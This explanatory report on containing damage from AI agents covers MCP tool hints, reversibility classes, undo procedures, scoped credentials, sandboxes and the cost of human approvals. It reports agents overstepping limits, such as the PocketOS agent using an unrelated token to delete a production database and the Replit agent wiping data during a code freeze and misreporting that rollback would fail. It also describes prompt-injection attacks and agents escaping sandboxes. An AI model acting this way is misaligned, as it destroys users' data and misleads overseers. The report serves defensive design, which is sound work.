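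The reliability of the hints also depends on the server's developer. An attacker can publish a server that marks its file deletion tool as read-only, and a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools could then delete files without asking the user. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create MCP, asked how a client could use information it can't trust. The compromise was to call all of this information hints, and the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no change to the four hints in the July 2026 revision.

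Honest developers can mislead clients too, when a tool's description doesn't match its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines such tools and advises clients to check tools before exposing them to an agent and to disable any that don't behave as declared.

Many hints also carry no information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted the hints on 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. Developers had marked 52.8% of the tools read-only and also set destructiveHint, which has no meaning on a read-only tool. One publisher accounts for much of this, but the share is still 26.0% without that publisher's tools.

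Waghmare and Sufi tested how far trusted hints could replace their registry. They rated read-only tools R0. Among the others, they rated open-world tools R4, closed-world tools that only add things R1, and closed-world destructive tools R3. They could verify the hints of 481 tools, and for 118 of these (24.5%) the rating based on hints differed from the registry's.

The hints gave a higher class in 85 cases. In 81 of them, the cause was the rule that open-world tools are R4. That rule is too blunt, because a tool that contacts an outside service can still make changes that its user is able to reverse. Another 13 differences were unavoidable, because no combination of hints leads to R2. (Eleven of those are also among the 81.)

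The 33 cases in which the hints gave a lower class than the registry are more worrying. They include ten tools that the hints put at R0 and the registry at R4, so a client that relied on the hints would run them without asking anyone. The study didn't establish which label was right in each case.

A hint also applies to a whole tool and can't change with the arguments of a call. An interest group at the Model Context Protocol is considering annotations that a server could set at run time. Until those exist, an operator can use hints from servers it trusts to draft a list of classes, but must then review the list by hand.

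### Would the classes have stopped the right calls?

Waghmare and Sufi also applied several approval rules to recordings of 2,158 earlier agent runs. 1,046 came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and 1,112 from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. They checked each recorded call, without rerunning the agents, to see whether a rule would have required a person's approval first.

Attackers had planted instructions in 949 of the runs, and 47 of those attacks succeeded. The researchers could link 29 of the 47 to specific actions, which a good rule should catch. The other 1,209 runs were benign, so every request for approval in them interrupts the user without stopping an attack.

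| Rule | Requests for approval in 1,209 benign runs | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Successful benign runs without any request, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 | 312 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 | 118 |
| Reversibility Classes with session guard | 1,904 | 29 | 119 |

The session guard is an extra rule that depends on what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, a call that could send data out counts as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. The list was empty in this test.

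The guard caught all 29 attacks, but the 11 that the simpler write rule missed all involved fetching a web page, which can leak data because the address an agent requests may contain a secret. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same as the write rule. The result is a good reason to watch what an agent fetches after it has read private data, but it provides little evidence about the five classes.

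The classes didn't reduce the number of approval requests, although Waghmare and Sufi had expected them to. The guard would have interrupted about 22% of the calls in benign runs, or 1.6 calls per run, and someone has to be paid to answer these requests. Saving files before the agent changed them would have removed only one request from the benign runs, because so few recorded calls met the conditions for R1.

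All the recordings come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Newer models may use different tools and be vulnerable to different attacks. A replay also can't show how a real refusal would have changed the rest of a run.

### When undoing a mistake erases someone else's work

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one paragraph of a shared file, and a colleague then rewrites another paragraph. If the operator undoes the mistake by restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit, this also erases the colleague's work. Because of this later-writer problem, an otherwise safe undo can cause new damage.

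Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a file after an agent had made a mistaken edit and a colleague had then changed the file. They tried each on four variants of a short text. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the colleague's change every time. The second method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. This protected the colleague's work but left the mistake for a person to fix. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

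The same thing happened with a table that an agent created in SQLite, a widely used database program. The obvious way to undo this was to delete the table, but when someone had added a row in the meantime, that erased the row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compares only those two states would report a perfect recovery.

The registry's recommended undo can also fail in Git, the version control system that most programmers use. To undo an agent's commit (a saved set of changes), the registry recommends a command that removes the latest commit from the branch. If a colleague had committed something after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit and kept the agent's. The colleague's file stayed on disk, so the work was recoverable.

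An undo procedure needs to record both what was there before the agent's action and what the action produced. It can then check whether anything has changed since, and hand the case to a person if something has. Undoing the smallest possible piece also helps. In one test, a command reversed an agent's update to a single database row only if the row still held the agent's value. Later changes to other rows survived, and when someone had changed the same row, the command correctly did nothing.

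Many databases can cancel a group of changes, but only until the program commits them (makes them permanent). The SQLite tool committed each update before it returned a result to the agent, so a later command to cancel the update had no effect.

The tests also exposed problems with the labels. The Git undo restored the files after an ordinary commit, but after a commit that completed a merge, it lost Git's record of the merge in progress, so the tool's R1 label holds only under certain conditions. Closing a browser tab was even harder to classify. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box when the tab was reopened with the browser's own command, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich editor (one with formatting buttons). All three restored the text if the web page had saved every keystroke locally.

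*Revisable by Design* defines the reversibility of a whole task as a ratio that depends on the task's tools and is known before the task begins. These experiments are a problem for that definition because what could be restored also depended on the browser, the text editor, and what other people did afterward.

The researchers wrote the recovery programs for the study, and the classification software doesn't include any of them. All the tests used small, invented files and databases, and only one person wrote to them at a time. The tests show that these failures can happen, but not how often they do.

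### Searching for an inverse at run time

Before an agent makes a call that would change anything, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to undo it. The system, built for agents that run on small models, reconstructs the current state from the database and the calls so far. It then searches a hand-written list of relations between tools for a sequence that would undo the call.

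Each relation has a score. For an exact inverse, such as a tool that restores what another tool removed, the score is the confidence that the list's author assigned to it. The same applies to an action that can reverse itself under some condition, as long as the condition holds at that moment. For a compensation, the confidence is reduced by the author's estimate of the loss, so 95% confidence and a 10% loss give a score of 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. Actions that use up something irreplaceable or reach the outside world, such as sending an email, score zero.

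The sequence's score is the lowest score of any step, so one irreversible step makes it zero. POLAR vetoes the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench with six models. Average scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest got worse. Retail results were much worse, with one model losing 0.24 points.

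The search may not have produced even the airline gains. In a separate test on one model, the researchers allowed only exact inverses. The airline list contains none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet this version gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for full POLAR. A weak agent may do better when something stops it from acting.

The retail losses may have occurred because POLAR blocked actions that customers had requested. It most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because these have effects outside the system. Irreversible actions may need more checking, but a shop can't refuse all of them and still serve its customers.

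POLAR never carried out any of the undo sequences it found, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. Like the registry, it depends on people's judgments about each tool. If whoever writes the list includes an inverse for a tool but forgets that the tool notifies an outsider, POLAR can approve the call. Its advantage is that it can take account of the current state, for example by approving a booking only while free cancellation is possible. For an operator with a few dozen tools, declared classes are easier to review in advance, and an expiry date in the record covers many of the same cases. Waghmare and Sufi suggest combining the two methods but haven't tried it.

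### Six calls of one assistant

Suppose a small online shop has an assistant that handles orders, mail and travel. The table classifies six of its calls.

| Call | What could be restored, by whom and until when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | There is nothing to restore | R0 |
| Edit the staff guide to returns | The shop can restore the saved version until the service deletes it; after a colleague's edit, only a merge is safe | R1 |
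| Book a hotel room with free cancellation until Friday | The assistant can cancel until Friday, though the hotel has seen the booking | R2, then at least R3 |
| Refund $80 to a customer | The shop can ask for the money, but only the customer can send it back | R3 |
| Email the quarterly figures to the boss | Nobody can restore anything once the message has gone out | R4 |
| Run a database query | This depends on the query | R0 to R4 |

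The last call uses execute_sql, a real tool described in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*. It runs any query the agent passes to it in SQL, the standard language for databases. A query might look up a single order or delete every order the shop has taken.

Such a tool should start at R4, with rules that lower the class for specific arguments. A rule might assign R0 to a query that looks up one order by its number and matches an approved template exactly. A rule shouldn't lower the class just because a query begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, since such a query can call a function that changes data. Blocking queries that contain words like DELETE is also inadequate, because it lets through every dangerous query the rule's author didn't think of.

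A query that changes data is R1 only if it meets the three conditions. A correction to an internal stock count can qualify if the program first saves the old value, the shop is allowed to write it back, and no customer or supplier sees the count. A change to a price on the shop's website doesn't qualify, because customers may see the wrong price and buy at it before anyone notices the error.

Even an R0 query can cost money. Google charges each query to the project named in the call, and MCP's definition of a read-only tool doesn't take into account the use of computing resources. The shop therefore needs to give this tool a spending limit as well as a class.

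## Limiting what an agent can reach

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The operator could have prevented this at several points by limiting the agent's access.

Patil and colleagues call such limits damage confinement. The operator decides in advance how bad an outcome it can accept and restricts the agent's access accordingly. In their example, a user accepts the risk of a pizza being delivered to the wrong address but doesn't want the agent to deal with the bank.

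### The PocketOS deletion

The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By Crane's account, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database, at the cloud provider Railway.

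To do that, the agent needed an API token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every kind of request, including deletion. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold production data that customers were using.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can write a plausible explanation for almost any mistake.

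Crane wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of these customers. He spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway, which also keeps off-site disaster backups for all customers, recovered the database, according to Abdelwahab in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane confirmed the recovery on April 27, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. It is less clear what happened to the ordinary backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable in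 the dashboard, while Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes them all. Either way, PocketOS couldn't get its recent data back without Railway's help.

The two accounts also differ on the token. Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, for one workspace or for one project and environment, but writes that this token covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious. Crane is still partly right, because Abdelwahab doesn't describe any token that is limited to certain operations. A token for one project could presumably delete its volumes as well as change its domains.

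Several limits would have stopped the deletion or made it much less serious.

| Limit | Effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| Token for the staging environment only | Railway refuses to delete a volume that belongs to production |
| Token for domain settings only | Railway refuses to delete any volume |
| Sandbox with only the files for the task | The agent doesn't find the token |
| Network access without Railway's API | The request never reaches Railway |
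| Delay before permanent deletion | PocketOS cancels the deletion and has a short outage |
| Recent backup in a separate account | PocketOS restores its data without Railway's help |

Before the incident, Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour delay, but its API did not. The company has since added the delay to the API.

### Which causes recur

In the Replit deletion of July 2025, the agent was likewise working in development and could write to production. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. It then told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit later began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

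*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by alexeyondata, describes how the course platform DataTalks.Club lost its production systems in February 2026. The platform used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. The developer had added a new website to the same setup to save $5 to $10 a month, against the agent's advice. Terraform then created duplicate resources because the state file was on an old computer. The agent was supposed to delete only the duplicates, but it unpacked the old state file, which listed the whole course platform, and ran a command that destroys everything in the file. The automatic snapshots disappeared as well. Amazon's support staff found one that the developer couldn't see and restored it a day later.

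Test and live data were also poorly separated in a September 2026 case, which TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A test copy of a project contained 614 folders that were links to the developer's live files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files, along with the stored history needed to restore them. The developer had no remote backup. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026), from July, describes an agent that mistook a production database for the test one. In that case, backups restored only part of the data.

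The Financial Times, as quoted by The Decoder, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused an outage in December 2025 when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon instead blames a role with misconfigured access for the disruption, which affected one service in one region, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused it. Even if this is true, it is a reason to limit access, and Amazon responded by requiring a second person's review for production access.

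In most of these cases, test work shared something with production, such as a token, a state file or a linked folder. The agent could also do far more than its task required, and the backups were often missing or could be deleted by the same command. These are publicised accidents, some known only from one person's account, so they can't show how common such deletions are.

### Separate environments

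An operator should set up separate environments before giving the agent any credentials. Staging and production need different accounts, databases and keys, because a token that works in both would let the agent reach production from staging. The staging copy should contain invented data, and the operator should search it for links that lead out of it. To test the separation, the operator can try to reach production from the agent's environment with every key and file the agent can read. The attempt should fail.

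This protects production while an agent is in development or testing. An agent in regular use has to change real data, so it needs the other limits too.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The principle of least privilege dates from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. They wrote that a program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" and have no access by default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that coding agents routinely reverse this by starting with the files, credentials and network access of the person who installed them.

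Operators need to limit how an agent can use its tools as well as which tools it gets. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. If the operator only puts the tool on an approved list, the agent can still pay anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which to limit access. The table applies them to the online shop from the previous section.

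| Level | Limit for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| Tools | It has a refund tool but no tool for deleting customer accounts |
| Calls | The refund tool is available only while it handles a return |
| Arguments | Refunds go only to the card that paid, up to the price of the order |
| Data | An order lookup returns the delivery status without the card details |
| Delegation | A second agent that translates messages gets no access to orders |

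Giving an agent a powerful tool and hoping it will choose a weaker one when it can is risky. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. Agents do this more often after a temporary failure, according to research cited in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). The PocketOS agent did something similar when it looked for a stronger token after a credential error.

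Add-ons can give an agent access it doesn't need. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code for particular jobs, and confirmed that 6,590 (about 10%) could do more than the user's task required.

The minimum set of permissions for a task can also be hard to identify. Two permissions may each be enough, but one also gives access to some contacts and the other to some files. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions for about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2% of tasks in Google's services. Risk ratings don't always help the operator choose. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept API requests) and one that reaches 11. The operator has to look up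 what each permission allows and decide which extra access would do less harm.

Credentials should also expire quickly. Railway's MCP server issues short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk, and lets the user choose the projects they cover. A short lifetime helps with old tokens left in forgotten files, like the one at PocketOS. It doesn't slow down an agent that already holds a valid token, and nine seconds is shorter than almost any token's lifetime.

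An agent's access can expire partway through a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that changes a timeout setting in one file and then has to carry the change over to a second file. A monitor grants access to the second file for that step, then withdraws it. The agent can request only access that the operator has declared in advance.

### Caps on money and speed

An agent can make some mistakes without exceeding its permissions, such as refunding a customer who isn't entitled to a refund. A cap limits the total damage from these mistakes. If the shop allows refunds of at most $100 each and $1,000 a day, a faulty assistant can cost it no more than $1,000 a day through refunds.

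The payment service should enforce the cap. If it can't, the code that holds the payment key should. The cap has to cover all running copies of the agent together, because ten copies with separate limits of $1,000 could lose $10,000.

Rate caps need to count the items an agent deletes, rather than only the requests it sends. PocketOS lost its database to a single request, so a limit of ten requests a minute would have made no difference. In the case with the linked folders, the cleanup removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 540 per second. A program that paused after 100 deletions and asked a person would have kept the loss to 100 files. But it would have interrupted the intended part of the cleanup, which covered about 7,300 files, so someone would have had to approve a higher limit for that job.

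### Backups the agent can't delete

Backups protect against an agent only if it can't use its credentials to delete or overwrite them. After the DataTalks.Club deletion, the developer made copies that Terraform doesn't manage and put some in separate storage that keeps old versions. The developer also switched on deletion protection, but concedes that a command can switch it off. An agent with administrator access could run that command, so at least one copy should be in an account the agent has no credentials for.

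Backups also need testing. At DataTalks.Club, an automatic job now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it. This confirms that the backup works and leaves a recent replica ready for an emergency.

A backup may cover only certain kinds of loss. The disaster snapshot that saved PocketOS was for the deletion of a whole volume. Another Railway customer lost data through a command inside a running database, which a reply in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* calls a very different scenario. For this kind of mistake, Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which uses an archive in separate storage to return a database to any moment the archive covers. Railway's documentation warns that restoring an ordinary volume backup removes any newer ones, so an agent shouldn't be able to start a restore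 on its own.

### Sandboxes with restricted networks

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, where a program can use only the files and connections the operator provides. Patil and colleagues recommend running code written by a model in a sandbox that has only the necessary files and restricts network access.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss in August 2026 that limits on file access would have prevented. The agent was testing a check meant to protect the home directory from deletion. The check worked, but the cleanup step reused a variable from the test and deleted the directory. The developer recovered most of the data from other sources. In a sandbox that contained only the project folder, the same bug would have destroyed at most that folder.

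Limiting an agent's network access protects secrets as well as data. An agent with open internet access can send anything it reads to any address, and restoring a backup cannot undo the leak. The operator should block all connections by default and allow only the ones the task needs. The list of allowed sites should be short, because even an allowed site can leak data if it accepts uploads or comments.

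Sandboxes can fail too. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents being tested had reached external systems without authorisation. An operator should therefore test the sandbox itself and keep production credentials out of it wherever possible.

Isolation also can't ensure that the agent does what the user meant, as Patil and colleagues point out. A sandboxed assistant that is allowed to send email can still send it to the wrong person.

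### How GoEx handles credentials

GoEx, a program built by Patil and colleagues, stores a user's keys on the user's own device in a "Secret Intelligent Vault". For each task, the vault releases only the keys for the services involved. For example, if the user asks to invite a friend to lunch by email, the vault releases the email key but not the bank key.

The paper also proposes symbolic credentials, placeholders that replace real secrets in the text sent to the model. The model can write code that uses the placeholder without receiving the secret, but the code still needs the real key to run. For Slack, GoEx gives the model the path of a file that contains the key and makes the file available in the container where the model's code runs. This keeps the key out of the model's input, but the code can still read it and could send it elsewhere if the network is open. It would be safer for a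 separate program outside the container to add the key to approved requests.

The access control is coarse. A user might let the agent read email but not send it. This would prevent the misdirected message in the paper's running example, but it would also keep the agent from doing the task the user wanted done.

By default, GoEx chooses which credentials to release with a substring check that searches the user's request for service names. "I would like to send a slack message" releases the Slack key. The rule is simple and can't be changed by persuasion, but it is a poor guide to what the user wants. It would release the Slack key for "Don't post this on Slack" and no key for "tell the team I'm running late." If the user pastes an email into the request, the check also matches any service named in the email, so a stranger can influence which keys the agent gets.

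The check also can't narrow the access that a broad key grants. If PocketOS had kept its token in such a vault, a request that mentioned Railway would still have given access to the whole account. Developers can replace the substring check with their own rule. Patil and colleagues leave open how best to find the minimum permissions for a task. A model can propose them for any request, but a list that a person prepares in advance gives stronger guarantees.

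### Why written instructions don't enforce anything

The PocketOS agent deleted data even though Cursor's instructions to the model and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited it from running destructive commands unless asked. The Replit agent also deleted data, despite explicit instructions to make no changes without approval.

Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing." An instruction in the prompt makes a forbidden tool call less likely, but if the model produces one, the surrounding program will still carry it out unless separate code blocks it. The service that receives the call then checks whether the access token is valid, but it doesn't receive the instruction.

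Instructions are worth writing because they probably reduce the number of mistakes, but they don't limit the worst case. If an agent's token lacks permission to delete volumes, the agent can't use it to delete them, whether the model follows its instructions, misreads them or never receives them.

Prompt injection makes these limits more important, because an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one gets past the agent's instructions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) explains that a coding agent may find hostile instructions in project files, source comments or tool output. It cites a study in which attacks on widely used coding editors succeeded up to 84% of the time. In one 2025 flaw, injected text led Cursor to create an MCP configuration file, which let the attacker run code.

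The frequency of accidental mistakes is therefore a poor estimate of the risk. An agent that accidentally sends one email in 100,000 to the wrong person might send one to the wrong person nearly every time it encounters a well-written attack.

### Keeping untrusted text away from privileged actions

Prompt injection requires both hostile text and a tool that can act on it, so an operator can divide the work between two agents. One reads incoming email and has no tools that change anything, and the other acts on orders but never sees the email. *Authority Is Not a String* argues that this requires separate permissions for each agent, because one policy for the whole task would give both the same access.

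The reading agent shouldn't pass free text to the acting agent, since a summary can repeat the attacker's instructions. It is safer to pass values that ordinary code can check, such as an order number and one of four reasons for a return. An attacker can still supply a false order number, so the code also has to confirm that the order belongs to the sender.

ToolFence fixes the permissions before the agent reads any outside content. A separate model call receives only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, and turns these into rules for each tool and its sensitive arguments. If the user asks for a $50 payment to Anna, the rules can fix both the recipient and the amount. A malicious web page the agent reads later can't change these rules.

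Narrow rules are harder to write when the necessary information is in an untrusted document. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the account number may appear only in the invoice, so nobody can put it into the rules beforehand. The program that enforces the rules can compare the number with a list of known suppliers or ask a person. Otherwise, it must either refuse a legitimate payment or trust the document. The request may also be too vague to turn into narrow rules.

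Such refusals are the main drawback of these designs, and few published figures show how large it is. *PRISM* (2026) learns a set of roles from records of earlier tasks and assigns each new task to a role from its description alone. This reduced the permissions per role by 78.3% and cut the blast radius, a measure of how much damage an agent could do, to 15.9% of its value with full access. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks under these limits. The loss caused by the limits is the difference between that figure and the same agents' success rate with full access, not the whole 21.8% of tasks they failed to complete. In 88.7% of cases, PRISM correctly predicted whether a permission was necessary, which suggests that some tasks failed because the agent lacked a permission it needed.

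SkillScope cut unnecessary actions by 88.56%, and the paper reports that legitimate tasks still worked. That may not hold everywhere, since POLAR had losses on retail tasks. Results from different systems are hard to compare because researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate them. *Authorization Architectures* recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

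An operator can measure how many tasks the planned limits stop its agent from completing by running the release test twice, once with full access to the copied services and once with the limits. Tasks that succeed only in the first run show where the limits are too tight. For each of these tasks, the operator can add a specific permission or leave it to a person.

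## Deciding which actions a person checks, and when

A person can catch some of the mistakes an agent makes within its permissions, but checking takes time, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them. An operator therefore has to decide which actions a person should check, and whether to check them before or after the agent acts.

### Checking results instead of proposals

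Patil and colleagues distinguish pre-facto validation, which checks an action before it runs, from post-facto validation, which checks its result. They argue that results are often much easier to judge than code, which people find hard to understand. Suppose the shop's assistant writes a 60-line script to tidy up 400 customer addresses, and a bug in the script deletes the apartment numbers. The owner probably can't find the bug by reading the script, but anyone who scans the new addresses can see that the numbers are missing.

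Short commands can be just as hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

Patil and colleagues prefer checking results to checking the process that produced them, with an exception. They write that it is probably better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, but that it might be better to check the process behind an audit report. A wrong total in an audit report looks as plausible as the right one, so a reader needs to know which records the auditor examined. They call their preference for checking results "somewhat philosophical", and they didn't test it on users.

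The exception covers a lot of office work. If an agent summarises supplier invoices and skips one supplier, the summary looks complete, and only someone who goes back to the invoices will notice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they reviewed lists of an agent's steps, and felt overwhelmed by long ones. Many participants in the controlled study redid the task themselves in a browser, which checks the result but saves no work. Better displays may not solve the problem. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites research in which an interface designed for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

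People may also not realise that they have stopped checking. In interviews with 12 users for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe paying less attention to an agent's work, but didn't necessarily notice it as it happened. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) observed that developers also use shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct.

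These studies don't refute Patil and colleagues, because they didn't compare people judging the same action before and after it ran. But Patil and colleagues' argument works only if the error is visible in the result and someone checks while they can still undo the action. Reviewing a hotel booking on Monday is too late if free cancellation ended on Friday, and reviewing an email after it is sent can reveal a mistake but not undo it.

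### When a check beforehand is worth its cost

An operator can decide whether to check an action beforehand by comparing the loss that the check prevents with its cost. A check is worthwhile when

d · p · L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss that remains after any undo, d is the share of errors the checker catches, and c is the cost of one check.

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an agent gets 2 in 1,000 actions wrong (p = 0.002) and a careful person catches 80% of the errors (d = 0.8). A check takes 30 seconds of work at $60 an hour, so c is $0.50. The table applies these figures to five of the shop's actions.

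| Action | Loss if wrong (L) | Loss prevented per check (d·p·L) | Check beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a thank-you note | $1 | Less than $0.01 | No |
| Refund $20 | $20 | $0.03 | No |
| Refund $80 | $80 | $0.13 | No |
| Change a price on the website | $1,000 | $1.60 | Yes |
| Email confidential figures | $5,000 | $8.00 | Yes |

The break-even loss is $312.50. The rule differs from a policy based only on reversibility, which would require approval for both the thank-you note and the refunds. For small refunds, a daily cap is cheaper protection than a person's approval.

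If hurried approval cuts d to 0.05, checking the $5,000 email prevents an average loss of $0.50, so the check only breaks even. The button and the staff are the same as when the check was clearly useful, and the approval log would not show that it had stopped being useful.

L also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. Suppose a wrong stock entry costs $50 if someone finds and corrects it, but $5,000 if nobody does. If later reviews find 60% of such errors, the expected loss is 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $5,000, or $2,030. A check beforehand then prevents an average loss of $3.25 and is worth its cost, even though the entry is fully reversible. If later reviews found every error, L would be $50 and the check would cost more than it saved.

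Checkers also refuse some correct actions. If they refuse 8% of them, and each of those refusals costs $5 in delay and annoyed customers, the average cost of a check rises by about $0.40 and the break-even loss rises from $312.50 to about $560.

The rule uses averages, so it works poorly when a single loss could ruin the business. An operator should require approval for actions that risk such a loss, or block them, even if the calculation narrowly favours letting them run. The value of p is also uncertain, and prompt injection can raise it sharply, so the operator should use a higher p for an action that the agent takes soon after reading a stranger's email.

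### How much work the approvals create

Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval policy to recorded runs and found that it would have generated about 1.57 approval requests per harmless run. An operator with 10,000 such runs a day would get 15,700 requests. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 131 hours a day, which is more than 16 people could do in eight-hour shifts.

With the illustrative figures above, about 31 of the 15,700 actions would be wrong. Careful reviewers would catch 25 of them, at about $310 per error caught. Hurried reviewers would catch one or two, at about $5,000 each.

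The assumption of 30 seconds is reasonable. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information the prompt contained. At those speeds, the daily total would be 71 to 168 hours. People can decide faster than that. In Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who had to allow or deny every action spent about eight seconds on each.

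People have much less to check if they review only irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. If that share held for the recorded runs, which averaged about seven calls each, 10,000 runs a day would produce 580 requests, or less than five hours of work. However, an Anthropic model made the estimate, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where most mistakes affect only files. An agent that emails customers all day would make a far higher share of irreversible calls.

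### What reviewers actually catch

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most commands are harmless. If 2 in 1,000 requests should be rejected, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8%.

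The company's experiment is much better evidence. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the d of 0.05 in the example above is realistic.

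People would probably do better at their own jobs, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where a deleted file did them no harm. The decline over a session may also partly reflect differences between people, since fast clickers could be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which supports a feature it was about to turn on by default. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of obvious dangers, and the real rate could be several times higher and still be poor.

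A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of its 290 reports partly to automatic approval, which users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since people may approve actions out of fatigue or pressure to deliver.

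Bad approvals have causes other than fatigue. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on actions a model flagged, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

The people who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones, although there were only 18 prompts. Excluding a harmless phone call to the airport, which most of them allowed, they approved 32%, including purchases, a permanent deletion and access to private messages. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because a person may be glad to have travel insurance they didn't ask for, especially when they aren't spending real money.

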